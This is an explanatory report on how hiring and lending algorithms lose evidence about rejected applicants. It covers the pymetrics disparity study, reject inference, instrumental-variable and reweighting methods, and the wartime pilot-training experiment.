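The pymetrics records are the best evidence on what happens when many employers use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each model was trained on at least 50 current employees and a set of random profiles. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

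The researchers first looked for racial disparities. US guidelines treat a selection process as having an adverse impact on a group if its selection rate is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions together, the models passed this test. They recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, so the researchers repeated the test for each position:

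| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Members of the group who applied to such a position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Group's applications that went to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations there at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

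Bana told Smith that an average can hide such gaps. If a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and scores it lower for finance jobs, the overall rates may look balanced even though the group's finance applicants are still at a disadvantage.

The disparities are surprising because the games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model. The researchers don't yet know what causes the disparities, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment (2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the study may have missed some affected positions.

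The researchers then looked at people who had applied to several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If each position had rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten. In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

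One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for any application in the next 330 days, so playing badly once could hurt all of those applications. Another is that employers sometimes used the same model. The researchers found 42 shared models, although few people applied to two companies with the same one.

About 84% of the people in the data applied to only one position, and just 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% figure represents only about 21 people. The 10% who failed at all four positions represent more than 3,500 people and are better evidence that rejections were linked.

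Repeated rejection doesn't by itself show that the models were wrong. Some applicants are weaker candidates for most jobs, so even employers who judged everyone separately and accurately would often reject the same people.

Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment to see how often the same people are rejected everywhere when employers don't share a vendor. In the experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Probably only some of those companies screened with software, and those that did probably used different vendors. Repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But Kline, Rose and Walters had made the résumés about equally appealing, apart from characteristics such as race and gender. Real applicants differ much more in quality, so the same people would probably be rejected repeatedly more often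 than chance predicts, even without a shared vendor. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the vendor caused all the extra repeated rejections at pymetrics.

To simulate whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. None of the 939 people with usable results was rejected by every model. The least successful person was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%.

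Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also considered a more plausible set of positions for each person, those that shared at least one applicant with a position the person had applied to. This gave each person an average of 145 models. People needed to apply to 25 positions chosen at random from their set to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. The average person in the data had applied to only 1.24 positions, so most never found out that another pymetrics model would have recommended them.

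The study's main limitation is that it measures recommendations and not whether they were right, so the 11,513 extra recommendations for Black applicants can't be counted as mistaken rejections. The results also come from a single vendor that used games and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

### How correlated rejections remove evidence

Employers that use different vendors can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, and the more accurate models made more similar errors. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also identifies errors that more than half of the tested models shared, which were about equally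 common for technical and soft skills.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had ranked people at random. But random ranking is a poor standard, because accurate models should agree about people who are unsuitable for the job, and some of the 20% probably deserved to be rejected. The simulation also gave all 20 employers the same job description, and real employers would differ more.

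Shared mistakes in screening remove evidence that might otherwise have existed at another company. Suppose ten employers each miss 80% of suitable applicants, as in the running example. The 240 suitable people whom one employer rejects then apply to the other nine. If there are enough vacancies and the employers' mistakes are independent, about 208 of the 240 get a job somewhere, since 1 − 0.8⁹ is about 87%. If all ten employers use the same model and cut-off, none of the 240 do.

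With a fixed number of jobs, Hedden and Raghavan's point still holds, and employers fill the same number of positions whether they share a model or judge applicants separately. But the choice affects whose outcomes they see. If they all use one model, they hire only people who scored well on it, so no employer sees how low scorers would have done. If they judge separately, some people who scored badly with one employer will be working for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm tends to explore less, favouring familiar kinds of candidate over those whose prospects are uncertain. They suggest that combining many different algorithms into one could avoid this loss, but doubt whether employers could do this in practice.

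Discouragement removes evidence too. If a suitable person gives up after several rejections, no employer will ever learn how well she would have worked.

When a rejected applicant succeeds elsewhere, the employer that rejected her rarely finds out. Even if it checked LinkedIn, as Aka and colleagues did, it would learn only that she had found work, not how well she was doing it.

A shared vendor could do better because it may have records on the same person from several employers. Suppose a model rejects someone at company X, and company Y later hires her for a similar job. If Y sends the vendor her performance reviews, the vendor can match them with the rejection at X. Bommasani and colleagues could follow people across employers because each applicant had a unique ID, and more than 500,000 had applied to more than one position. But the records contained recommendations but no data on job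 performance, so the researchers could only link one rejection to another.

Such a system would still have gaps. The people Y hires after X rejects them have passed Y's screening, so they are probably better than the average person X rejected. If the two companies use similar models, Y will hire few of the people X rejected. The jobs must also be similar enough for success in one to be evidence about success in the other.

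Linking records could also harm the people it is meant to help. A bad review from one manager might follow a worker to every employer that uses the vendor. On oDesk, where ratings are public, Pallais found that more detailed reviews helped people who had worked well and hurt those who had worked badly. Workers could remove a rating only by refunding their pay. A vendor could reduce this danger by using linked records only to test its models, not to score individual applicants.

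Rival employers that pool their data to train a shared model could also harm competition. Bommasani and colleagues note that privacy may sometimes rule out even anonymous links between employers. In that case, they suggest that government agencies monitor unemployment and the length of job searches. Those statistics could show that some people are taking longer to find work, but not which model rejected them or whether the rejection was wrong.

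## Estimating the missing outcomes from existing records

An employer may never find out how a rejected applicant did elsewhere, but it usually still has her application. Statisticians have several ways to use such records to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed. Since the records contain no outcomes for these applicants, every method has to add an assumption, and the estimate's reliability depends on how sound that assumption is.

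### Reject inference in lending

Lenders call this reject inference. An analyst assigns an outcome to each refused applicant and then trains a scoring model on refused and accepted applicants together. The assigned outcomes can outnumber the known ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, a US online lender. They cover 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 refused applications, so about 86% of the outcomes are missing.

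The crudest version labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cut-off augmentation trains a model on accepted borrowers, scores the refused applicants with it, and labels anyone above a chosen level of risk as a defaulter. Parcelling allows for the possibility that refused applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. If 20% of accepted borrowers in a score band defaulted, the analyst might guess a rate of 30% for refused applicants in the same band and label that share of them as defaulters, so the result depends on the guess.

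A 1979 method by the economist James Heckman fits two equations, one for who gets accepted and one for who repays. It allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated, so it suits lenders whose staff act on information missing from the data.

Kozodoi and colleagues could test these methods against real outcomes because Monedo had approved 1,967 loans at random. They trained a model with each method and measured its AUC. They also measured the share of bad loans among those the model would approve, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

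| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweight accepted borrowers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine corrections tested ranked above ignoring the refused applicants, and three of those four barely did. Labelling all refused applicants as bad risks came last, even though roughly three quarters or more of them probably were. Developers of hiring models do the same when they use all rejected applicants as negative examples.

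The researchers found guessed outcomes more useful for testing a model than for training one. Their procedure randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome, using the probability implied by an existing score. It then calculates the model's performance across accepted and refused applicants, repeats both steps many times and averages the results. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. In their profit calculation, better testing was worth about $29 per $375 loan and better training about $3. Even a biased score helped, because a rough guess about refused applicants distorted the test less than leaving them out.

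Reject inference can easily become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, trained a model on approved applicants and used it to score 264 refused ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, which the researchers took as evidence that the refusals were sound. The ratings could have come out differently, so they do show that the refused businesses resembled approved ones that got into trouble. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have defaulted.

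*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) makes a more basic objection, using 9,780 applications to a German bank that accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. Its author helped publish a correction for these data in 2013, but now concludes that the data don't identify what that correction adjusts for, because different assumptions about the refused applicants fit the records equally well.

The same paper cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) that retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall falls sharply. Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the model advances. In the running example, the model classifies 72% of all applicants correctly and advances 20% of the suitable ones. Suppose a retrained version advances only 50 people, of whom 45 succeed. Its accuracy rises to 74%, but its recall falls to 15%.

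Even the recorded features may not match between accepted and rejected applicants. LendingClub's files list the midpoint of a credit score range and an amount that staff may have reduced for accepted loans, but a single score and the full amount requested for refused applications. A model could treat these differences in record-keeping as differences between applicants. The problem is worse for employers, who often have interview notes on the people they hired and only a résumé for the rest.

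### Reweighting the people who were accepted

Reweighting leaves the missing outcomes blank and counts some accepted people more heavily, so that together they resemble all applicants. Each accepted person gets the weight

w(x) = 1 / P(D = 1 | X = x)

which is one divided by the chance that someone with the same record gets accepted. Suppose that in the running example 200 applicants had a referral and 800 didn't:

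| | Applicants | Accepted | Weight | Succeeded | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 200 | 60 | 3.33 | 54 | 180 |
| No referral | 800 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | | 60 | 300 |

The employer estimates that 300 applicants were suitable. It hired 60 of them, so it made 240 mistaken rejections, which is the right answer.

But six people account for 120 of the 300. One more success among them would have raised the estimate by 20, and luck alone could easily have put it anywhere between about 210 and 390. As the chance of acceptance approaches zero, the weights grow without limit, and so does this uncertainty.

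The method also assumes that the 40 people hired without a referral were typical of the 800. If a recruiter picked them after a phone call that she didn't record, perhaps only 5% of the other 760 would have succeeded. The true number of suitable applicants would then be 224, but the employer would still estimate 300.

In the Monedo data, reweighting slightly improved the training of models, but for testing them it was no better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a reweighted sample still contains only accepted borrowers, so it leaves out the kinds of applicant the lender always refused. They also adapted a "doubly robust" method, which combines weights with predicted outcomes and in theory needs only one of the two to be right. Its estimates of the bad-loan rate were typically off by about 12 percentage points, compared with under 4 for estimates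 that ignored the refused applicants.

### Lenient and strict screeners

When several people make the same kind of decision, some are more lenient than others. If an employer assigns applicants to screeners at random, each screener gets a similar group, and one screener's decisions can reveal another's mistakes. Suppose one screener accepts 20% of applicants and another accepts 40%:

| | Strict screener | Lenient screener | Difference |
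|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accepted | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Succeeded | 120 | 200 | 80 |

The lenient screener's group contained at least 200 suitable people. Apart from chance differences, the strict screener's group must also have contained at least 200, but she accepted only 120 of them. She therefore wrongly rejected at least 80 people. The employer learns this from job performance, without guessing why either screener rejected anyone. If the lenient screener accepts everyone the strict one would, the employer also knows that the 200 additional people the lenient screener accepts succeed 40% of the time.

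It still knows nothing about the 600 people in each group whom even the lenient screener would reject. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when the records can settle their outcomes too. They treat the choice of screener, Z, as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets accepted but is otherwise unrelated to how people turn out. Under one further condition, the chance of success for applicants with a given record is

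P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two screeners and identical records, this is the difference in successes divided by the difference in acceptances, or (0.20 − 0.12) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 40%. The formula therefore implies that 400 of every 1,000 applicants are suitable.

The formula also requires that the lenient screener's extra acceptances not depend on unrecorded qualities that predict success. This condition is unlikely to hold if the screeners are competent, because the extra people will mostly be borderline cases, better than those both screeners reject. If only 100 of the remaining 600 were suitable, the true share would be 30%. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula holds only when this condition does, and describe the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong. They also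 derive ranges for when those assumptions fail. In the example, the suitable share could be anywhere from 20%, if all 600 would fail, to 80%, if all would succeed.

Contraction, which Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in their 2017 study of bail, avoids guessing about those 600 people. It has four steps:

1. Take the cases of the most lenient decision-maker.
2. Use the model to rank the people she accepted.
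3. Remove the lowest-ranked people until the acceptance rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker.
4. Compare the outcomes of the people who are left with the outcomes of those the stricter decision-maker accepted.

Here the model would keep 200 of the lenient screener's 400. If 140 of them succeeded, the model would have done better than the strict screener, who had 120 successes. Every outcome in this comparison was observed. But contraction, which Chen and colleagues call a heuristic, tests the model only as a second filter after the lenient screener. Used alone, the model might accept some of the 600 people she rejected, and nobody knows how they would have done.

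Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea in the 2018 version of their bail study, because New York courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose whom else to jail. For the same increase in jailing, the algorithm's choices reduced crime more than those of stricter judges.

Their best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less reliable than the comparison between judges because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, and how those people would have behaved has to be estimated.

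Ashesh Rambachan's later study of New York judges uses a more cautious approach. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

Few employers assign applicants to recruiters at random, the way many courts assign cases to judges. Recruiters often specialise by job or region, so a recruiter who accepts more people may be getting better applicants. At small firms, the person who hires someone may also manage her, so the choice of screener can affect her performance directly, which invalidates the comparison. The method is most plausible at a large employer where applications for one job enter a shared queue.

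### Treating expert agreement as an outcome

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a way to handle cases that decision-makers almost always reject, which reweighting can't correct for. The analyst trains a model to predict the human decision. If the predicted chance of acceptance is below a threshold, such as 5%, the analyst treats the rejection as the true outcome. Reweighting then corrects for the remaining missing outcomes.

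They tried this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which cases to investigate, and the county learned whether a child had to leave home only for cases it investigated. The added labels made no difference to overall performance, apparently because the model could rarely be confident that workers would decline a case. The researchers then altered the data so that confident decisions not to investigate were always correct. A model trained without those cases made serious errors, and tests that used only investigated cases failed to detect them.

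Organisations usually record only one expert's opinion per case, which makes agreement between experts hard to measure. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction. If the prediction is confident and depends on many experts' decisions, they infer that the experts agree. In the hotline data, learning from such cases improved precision for at-risk children whom the county would not have removed from home.

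The approach assumes that experts who agree are right. The researchers say that the experts may share a mistake or a prejudice, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest checking whether the inferred labels differ across demographic groups, though a difference wouldn't establish whether the experts are wrong.

This assumption works poorly for finding mistaken rejections. Suppose recruiters had accepted only 30 of the 800 applicants without a referral. That is under 5%, so the analyst would record the other 770 as failures. If 15% of them were suitable, the training data would contain about 115 mistaken rejections labelled as correct. The method makes more sense where experts have good reason to be certain, for instance when a job legally requires a licence that the applicant doesn't have.

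### Iterative pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as if it were a real outcome. Chang and Wiens designed an iterative version for medical records, where doctors decide whom to test:

1. Train a model of the illness on tested patients.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test.
3. Fill in the missing results with the first model's predictions, as probabilities.
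4. Retrain the first model on everyone, with a penalty that lowers its predictions for untested patients who resemble those whom doctors often test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model stops changing.

The penalty offsets the advantage that frequently tested groups get from having more of their illnesses on record. In simulations and on hospital sepsis data, the method reduced performance differences between groups without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

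If a patient's chance of being tested is zero, the penalty has no effect and retraining reproduces the first guess. Chang and Wiens say that their method can't learn in this case, and that sharp testing thresholds leave "holes" in the training data. An employer with a strict cut-off could run the procedure until its predictions for low scorers stabilized, but those predictions would still depend on patterns among high scorers.

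Bias-aware self-learning, the best method in the Monedo test, also uses pseudo-labels, but only for a small, selected set of refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling more applicants made the training data more representative but added so many wrong labels that the model got worse. Most of the improvement came from filtering out unsuitable cases before labelling. In simulations where all the reasons for refusal were recorded, the method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost through missing outcomes.

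It helped only when the simulated lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, and it helped less when good and bad borrowers were hard to tell apart. The simulation, with 30% good borrowers, resembles the running example. But good and bad job applicants are probably harder to tell apart on paper than good and bad borrowers, so an employer should expect a smaller gain.

### Reporting a range

An analyst can also report the full range of answers consistent with the records, which is called partial identification. In the running example, the suitable share could be anything from 6% to 96%. A range that wide isn't much use by itself, but the analyst can add assumptions one at a time and show how much each one narrows it.

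With the two screeners, the range was 20% to 80%. It narrows if we assume that the lenient screener accepts everyone the strict one would, and that the people both reject are no more likely to succeed than the extra people the lenient screener accepts, 40% of whom succeed. At most 240 of the 600 people both reject would then be suitable, so the range becomes 20% to 44%. Someone who doubts these assumptions can still use the wider range.

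Liu, Molinari and Velez's *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (June 2026, revised October) applies this approach to a question a regulator might ask: is there another algorithm at least as accurate for each of two groups, and at least as fair, as the one in use? The current algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative is at least as good on all these measures and better on at least one.

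The first main result assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing. It covers yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates between the groups. Acceptance rates don't depend on the missing outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain. The researchers fill in every missing outcome in the way that makes the current algorithm look best. If an alternative still does better, they can construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

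Suppose 100 applicants have equivalent résumés, and recruiters hired 70 of them, of whom 55 succeeded. The employer's new algorithm rejects everyone with this résumé. Even if the other 30 would all have failed, which is the best case for the algorithm, rejecting all 100 would be wrong 55 times and accepting them all would be wrong 45 times, so the algorithm is making a mistake. This assumes that the figures are alike in both groups and that accepting these applicants wouldn't widen the gap between the groups' acceptance rates.

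If recruiters had hired only 40 of the 100, the records could not have proved the algorithm wrong even if all 40 had succeeded, because the other 60 might have failed. Proving it wrong in an example like this requires recorded successes for more than half of the applicants with a given résumé, which an employer that hires a tenth of its applicants will rarely have. The theorem also requires recorded successes and failures for every type of applicant, so it doesn't cover types that nobody accepted.

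The second main result gives the exact frontier for any measure of accuracy or fairness, using the same weights as reweighting. It assumes that the recorded features account for any link between acceptance and outcomes, and that every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance and some chance of rejection. Liu and colleagues warn that "soft information" from interviews or free text can violate the first assumption. They have not yet applied either result to real data, and are still developing the statistical test for the first result.

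Models can be about equally accurate while treating groups differently, so Coston and colleagues calculate a different range, from the smallest to the largest disparity among all models that perform about as well as the current one. They used this method to audit COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model that performed about as well. Their version for missing outcomes assumes that selection depended only on recorded features, so the range reflects the choice of model but not uncertainty about unrecorded reasons for rejection.

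### How a fixed cut-off removes the evidence

Reweighting and comparisons between screeners both require that similar people received different decisions. Recruiters provide this variation because they are inconsistent, but a fixed model with a fixed cut-off removes it.

If the software accepts everyone above a cut-off and no one below it, the weights above the cut-off are all 1, and there are no accepted people below it to weight. If two screeners both follow the software, they accept the same kinds of people, and the covariance formula becomes zero divided by zero. Contraction needs a lenient decision-maker to start from, and there isn't one. If an analyst treats consistent rejection as evidence that an applicant would have failed, the software will seem to be right every time, because it always applies the same cut-off.

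Knowing exactly why a lender refused people doesn't show whether they would have repaid. Monedo approved loans through a fully automated process, and the researchers still needed the randomly approved loans to find this out for the people it normally refused.

An employer that fully automates screening can therefore lose the evidence it needs to check whether the software works. It may have years of recruiters' inconsistent decisions to learn from when it introduces the model, but those records become less relevant as jobs and applicants change, and the automated system doesn't produce comparable new ones.

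Liu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, an algorithm can be on the fairness-accuracy frontier only if it gives each type of applicant a definite yes or no. A developer who seeks the best decisions for today's applicants will therefore tend to choose a rule that leaves no evidence about the people it rejects. Accepting a few people at random would restore that evidence but somewhat reduce immediate performance.

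### What an automated employer can still learn

Even with strict automation, the employer can make a reasonable guess about how people just below the cut-off would have performed. Suppose 9 of the 20 hires with the lowest passing scores succeed. If the chance of success changes gradually with the score, about 9 of the 20 people just below the cut-off would have succeeded too. That accounts for only about 9 of the 240 mistaken rejections in the running example, and the guess gets worse for people with lower scores.

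Bee and Narayan could compare census applicants on both sides of the pass mark, but an employer has job performance data only for people above its cut-off.

Replacing the model provides more evidence because the two versions reject different people. In the earlier example of two models that shared 70 of their 100 choices, 15 of the 30 people whom only the old model accepted had succeeded. If new applicants resemble the earlier ones, the new model will wrongly reject about 15 such people. The outcomes of the 30 people whom only the new model accepts will show how many of them the old model would have wrongly rejected. The employer will still have no outcomes for the other 870 applicants, whom both versions reject.

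To make these comparisons, the employer has to keep each version of the model and each application, with the score and cut-off used at the time. Kozodoi and colleagues note that an analyst can still treat outcomes as missing at random after a lender changes its model if the lender has fully documented its old rules. They also warn that storing data on rejected people raises privacy problems.

A change in the cut-off can be even more useful, especially if the reason for it has nothing to do with the applicants. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes an example from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which normally funds the medical research applications that reviewers rank above a certain cut-off. When a federal stimulus programme briefly relaxed that cut-off, the institute funded 165 projects it would otherwise have rejected, alongside 458 that met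 the usual standard. An employer that lowers its cut-off to fill a sudden rush of vacancies gets similar evidence about people between the old cut-off and the new one, though it should consider that people hired in a rush may get less training.

Of these sources, only human overrides can reach people far below the cut-off. But recruiters usually choose those people for a reason, so they probably succeed more often than low scorers in general would. Heckman's method is meant for this situation. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, it beat self-learning once staff overrode more than 20% of decisions, but it did very badly when there were few or no overrides.

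Random assignment would make overrides much more informative. Suppose a large employer randomly assigns 10,000 low-scoring applicants to each of two recruiters. The first overrides the software to hire 200 of them, and 100 succeed. The second overrides it to hire 600, and 220 succeed. If the second recruiter would also have chosen everyone the first one did, her 400 additional hires include 120 successes, a rate of 30%. The employer can work this out only if it records which applicants each recruiter saw and which hires were overrides.

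## Admitting some low-scoring applicants to see how they do

An employer that has no outcome data for low scorers can get some by hiring a few of them and recording how they do. Most organisations are reluctant, because they expect most of those people to fail. The US Army Air Forces tried it with pilots on a large scale during the Second World War.

### Training pilots whatever their scores

The Air Forces first gave would-be pilots a written qualifying examination. Those who passed spent about eight hours on further tests, some on paper and some on apparatus that measured skills such as coordination and reaction time. Psychologists combined the results into a pilot score from 1 to 9, called a stanine.

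In May 1943, Army Air Forces psychologists proposed sending about a thousand applicants into pilot training regardless of their test results. Flanagan (1948) reports in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* that some officers thought it unwise to run a study that "might reveal serious defects and weaknesses" in procedures that seemed to work well. Others wanted to leave research until peacetime, or thought the tests had already proved their worth. The Air Forces approved the study that June.

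The psychologists already had statistical corrections for the missing outcomes. But DuBois (1947) explains in *The Classification Program* that they wanted to check the assumptions behind those corrections and expected real results to convince laymen more than calculations would.

About 40 recruiting boards took part. Each accepted applicants until it had filled its quota, provided they passed the physical examination, had no criminal record and agreed to skip a preliminary college course. The boards therefore took men as they came, whatever their scores, instead of choosing low scorers at random. Flanagan judged the group typical of applicants in general. The men trained alongside ordinary cadets, and their instructors didn't have their scores, so low expectations couldn't easily affect the grading. The men might still have been identified, because each one's service record carried a special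 note and no pilot score.

Of the 1,143 men who entered training, 265 became pilots:

| Pilot score | Entered training | Graduated | Share who graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |
| 4–6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 7–9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| All | 1,143 | 265 | 23% |

Flanagan gives the totals and the figures for the highest and lowest scores, and the middle row is calculated by subtraction. The qualifying examination also predicted fairly well who would graduate. Of 405 men who had failed it, 46 (11%) graduated.

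So the tests were mostly right about low-scoring applicants. If the Air Forces had rejected everyone who scored 3 or less, they would have lost only 16 of the 265 applicants who became pilots. An employer that never sees how its rejected applicants would have done may be making many mistakes, but the missing outcomes aren't evidence of those mistakes.

The number of mistaken rejections also depends on the cut-off. The minimum pilot score rose from 5 in November 1943 to 7 in November 1944, according to *Stanines*, an Army Air Forces pamphlet on the programme. A minimum of 7 would have excluded 152 of the 265 men who graduated (57%). The Air Forces could set such a high minimum because it had more candidates than it could train. A good test can still reject most suitable people when places are scarce, as in the running example.

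### Why the test looked weak among selected men

Across all of training, the correlation between pilot score and success was 0.66, which Flanagan says compared well with the best predictions in education and industry. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, shows how much less predictive the test would have appeared without the experiment. For the first stages of training, the correlation was 0.64 among 1,036 of the men, but 0.18 among the 136 who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. The correlation for one of the component tests, on mechanical principles, fell from 0.44 to 0.03.

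The test was useful mainly for excluding low scorers. The selected men all had high scores, so the remaining differences between them did little to predict who would pass. An employer that had results only for these men might have abandoned the test as nearly useless.

Thorndike gives a standard correction for this problem, which the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1903. If r is the correlation among accepted people, and scores vary k times as widely among all applicants as among those accepted, the estimated correlation among all applicants is

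kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With r = 0.18 and k = 3, for example, the estimate is 0.48, which is much closer to the true value of 0.64 but still well below it. The formula also relies on the usual untested assumption that score and success are related in the same way below the cut-off as above it, and a correlation from only 136 men is imprecise.

### When seeing the mistakes doesn't help

Because the psychologists had outcomes for applicants at every score level, they could calculate the best weights for combining their tests. DuBois reports that these weights would have raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.69, and that some of this gain would have disappeared with a new group of men. Retraining on complete data, which employers lack, would therefore have made hardly any difference.

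One likely reason is that the existing weights were already good. The psychologists had based them on thousands of earlier cadets, including some low scorers who trained before the Air Forces set a minimum score. An employer whose model has learned only from high scorers might gain more.

The psychologists also investigated the 31 men whose results differed most from what their scores predicted. Of these, 15 had scored 8 or 9 and failed, and 16 had scored 2 or 3 and graduated. One officer spent about three months visiting their flying schools, reading their records and interviewing them.

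He thought motivation and emotional maturity explained many of the surprises. But a flight surgeon had already interviewed every man for half an hour to assess those qualities, and the surgeons' ratings didn't separate the two groups. The surgeons had rated only one of the 15 who failed as unsatisfactory, compared with four of the 16 who graduated.

Age looked more promising. Twelve of the 15 high scorers who failed were at least 23, compared with two of the 16 low scorers who graduated. The groups also differed in how many had married. The psychologists checked for both patterns among the much larger number of men with middling scores and found neither. With only 31 men and dozens of facts about each, some differences were bound to appear by chance.

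Some of the causes lay outside the applicants. According to DuBois, about two thirds of the low scorers who graduated had good or unusually considerate instructors, and about a third of the high scorers who failed had poor or unsympathetic ones. No test taken before training could have predicted which instructor a man would get. A screening model has the same limit, so an employer can learn that it wrongly rejected someone without learning anything that would help it recognise the next such person.

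### What the experiment cost

Of the 1,143 men the Air Forces trained in the experiment, 878 didn't become pilots. At the success rate of men who scored 7 or more, the same number of places would have produced about 650 pilots instead of 265. But the experiment used fewer than one in 200 of the places in wartime pilot training, which took in roughly 250,000 men.

The figures also show that a stricter standard requires more applicants. Without any screening, the Air Forces would have had to train about 430 men to produce 100 pilots. With a minimum score of 7, they would have had to train only about 176, but they would have needed about 1,010 applicants.

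Flanagan also reports 20 accidents in training aircraft. Five involved men who scored 7 or more, and 15 involved men with lower scores. The lower scorers had about twice as many accidents per graduate, but this comparison is unfair to them because it ignores the flying done by the hundreds who failed.

Four of the accidents were fatal, and all four involved men with pilot scores below 7 (4, 5, 6 and 6). None was among the lowest scorers, and three had at least the minimum score of November 1943, so ordinary screening might well have admitted them too. Three of the four men were breaking flying regulations at the time. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiment caused any of the deaths, but anyone planning a similar one for a dangerous job would have to expect some risk of this kind.

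### Ninety of the nine hundred

An ordinary employer doesn't need to accept everyone. In the running example, it could pick 90 of the 900 rejected applicants at random and interview them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the interview reveals exactly who would do well in the job. Since 240 of the 900 are suitable, the employer should find about 24.

Every rejected applicant had one chance in ten of an interview, so each result stands for ten people:

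| | People with results | Each counts as | Suitable people found | Estimated suitable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the model | 100 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected, then picked at random | 90 | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| Total | 190 | | 84 | 300 |

This is also reweighting, but the employer doesn't have to estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance because it set that chance itself. Since the draw is random, no unrecorded factors influence who is picked.

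Luck still affects the result. The estimated suitable share of the rejected group is 24/90, or 27%, with a standard error of

√(0.27 × 0.73 / 90) = 4.7 percentage points

Doubling this gives the usual margin of error, about 9 points either way. The employer can be fairly confident that about 160 to 320 of the people it rejected were suitable, and that its model found between 16% and 28% of all the suitable applicants. Before the interviews, its records were consistent with any share from 6.25% to 100%.

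The margin depends mainly on how many people the employer interviews, and hardly at all on how many it rejected. An employer that had turned away 90,000 people would also need only about 90 interviews for a margin of 9 points. Large employers therefore need far fewer random interviews, relative to how much they hire, than small ones do. Halving the margin in a large pool takes about four times as many interviews.

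Comparing groups also takes more people. If the employer interviewed 45 rejected people from each of two equal groups, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 18 points. That is enough to detect the extreme case described earlier, in which the model rejected 50 suitable people from one group and 190 from the other, because the interviews would find about five suitable people in the first group and 19 in the second. The employer would usually miss a gap of ten points.

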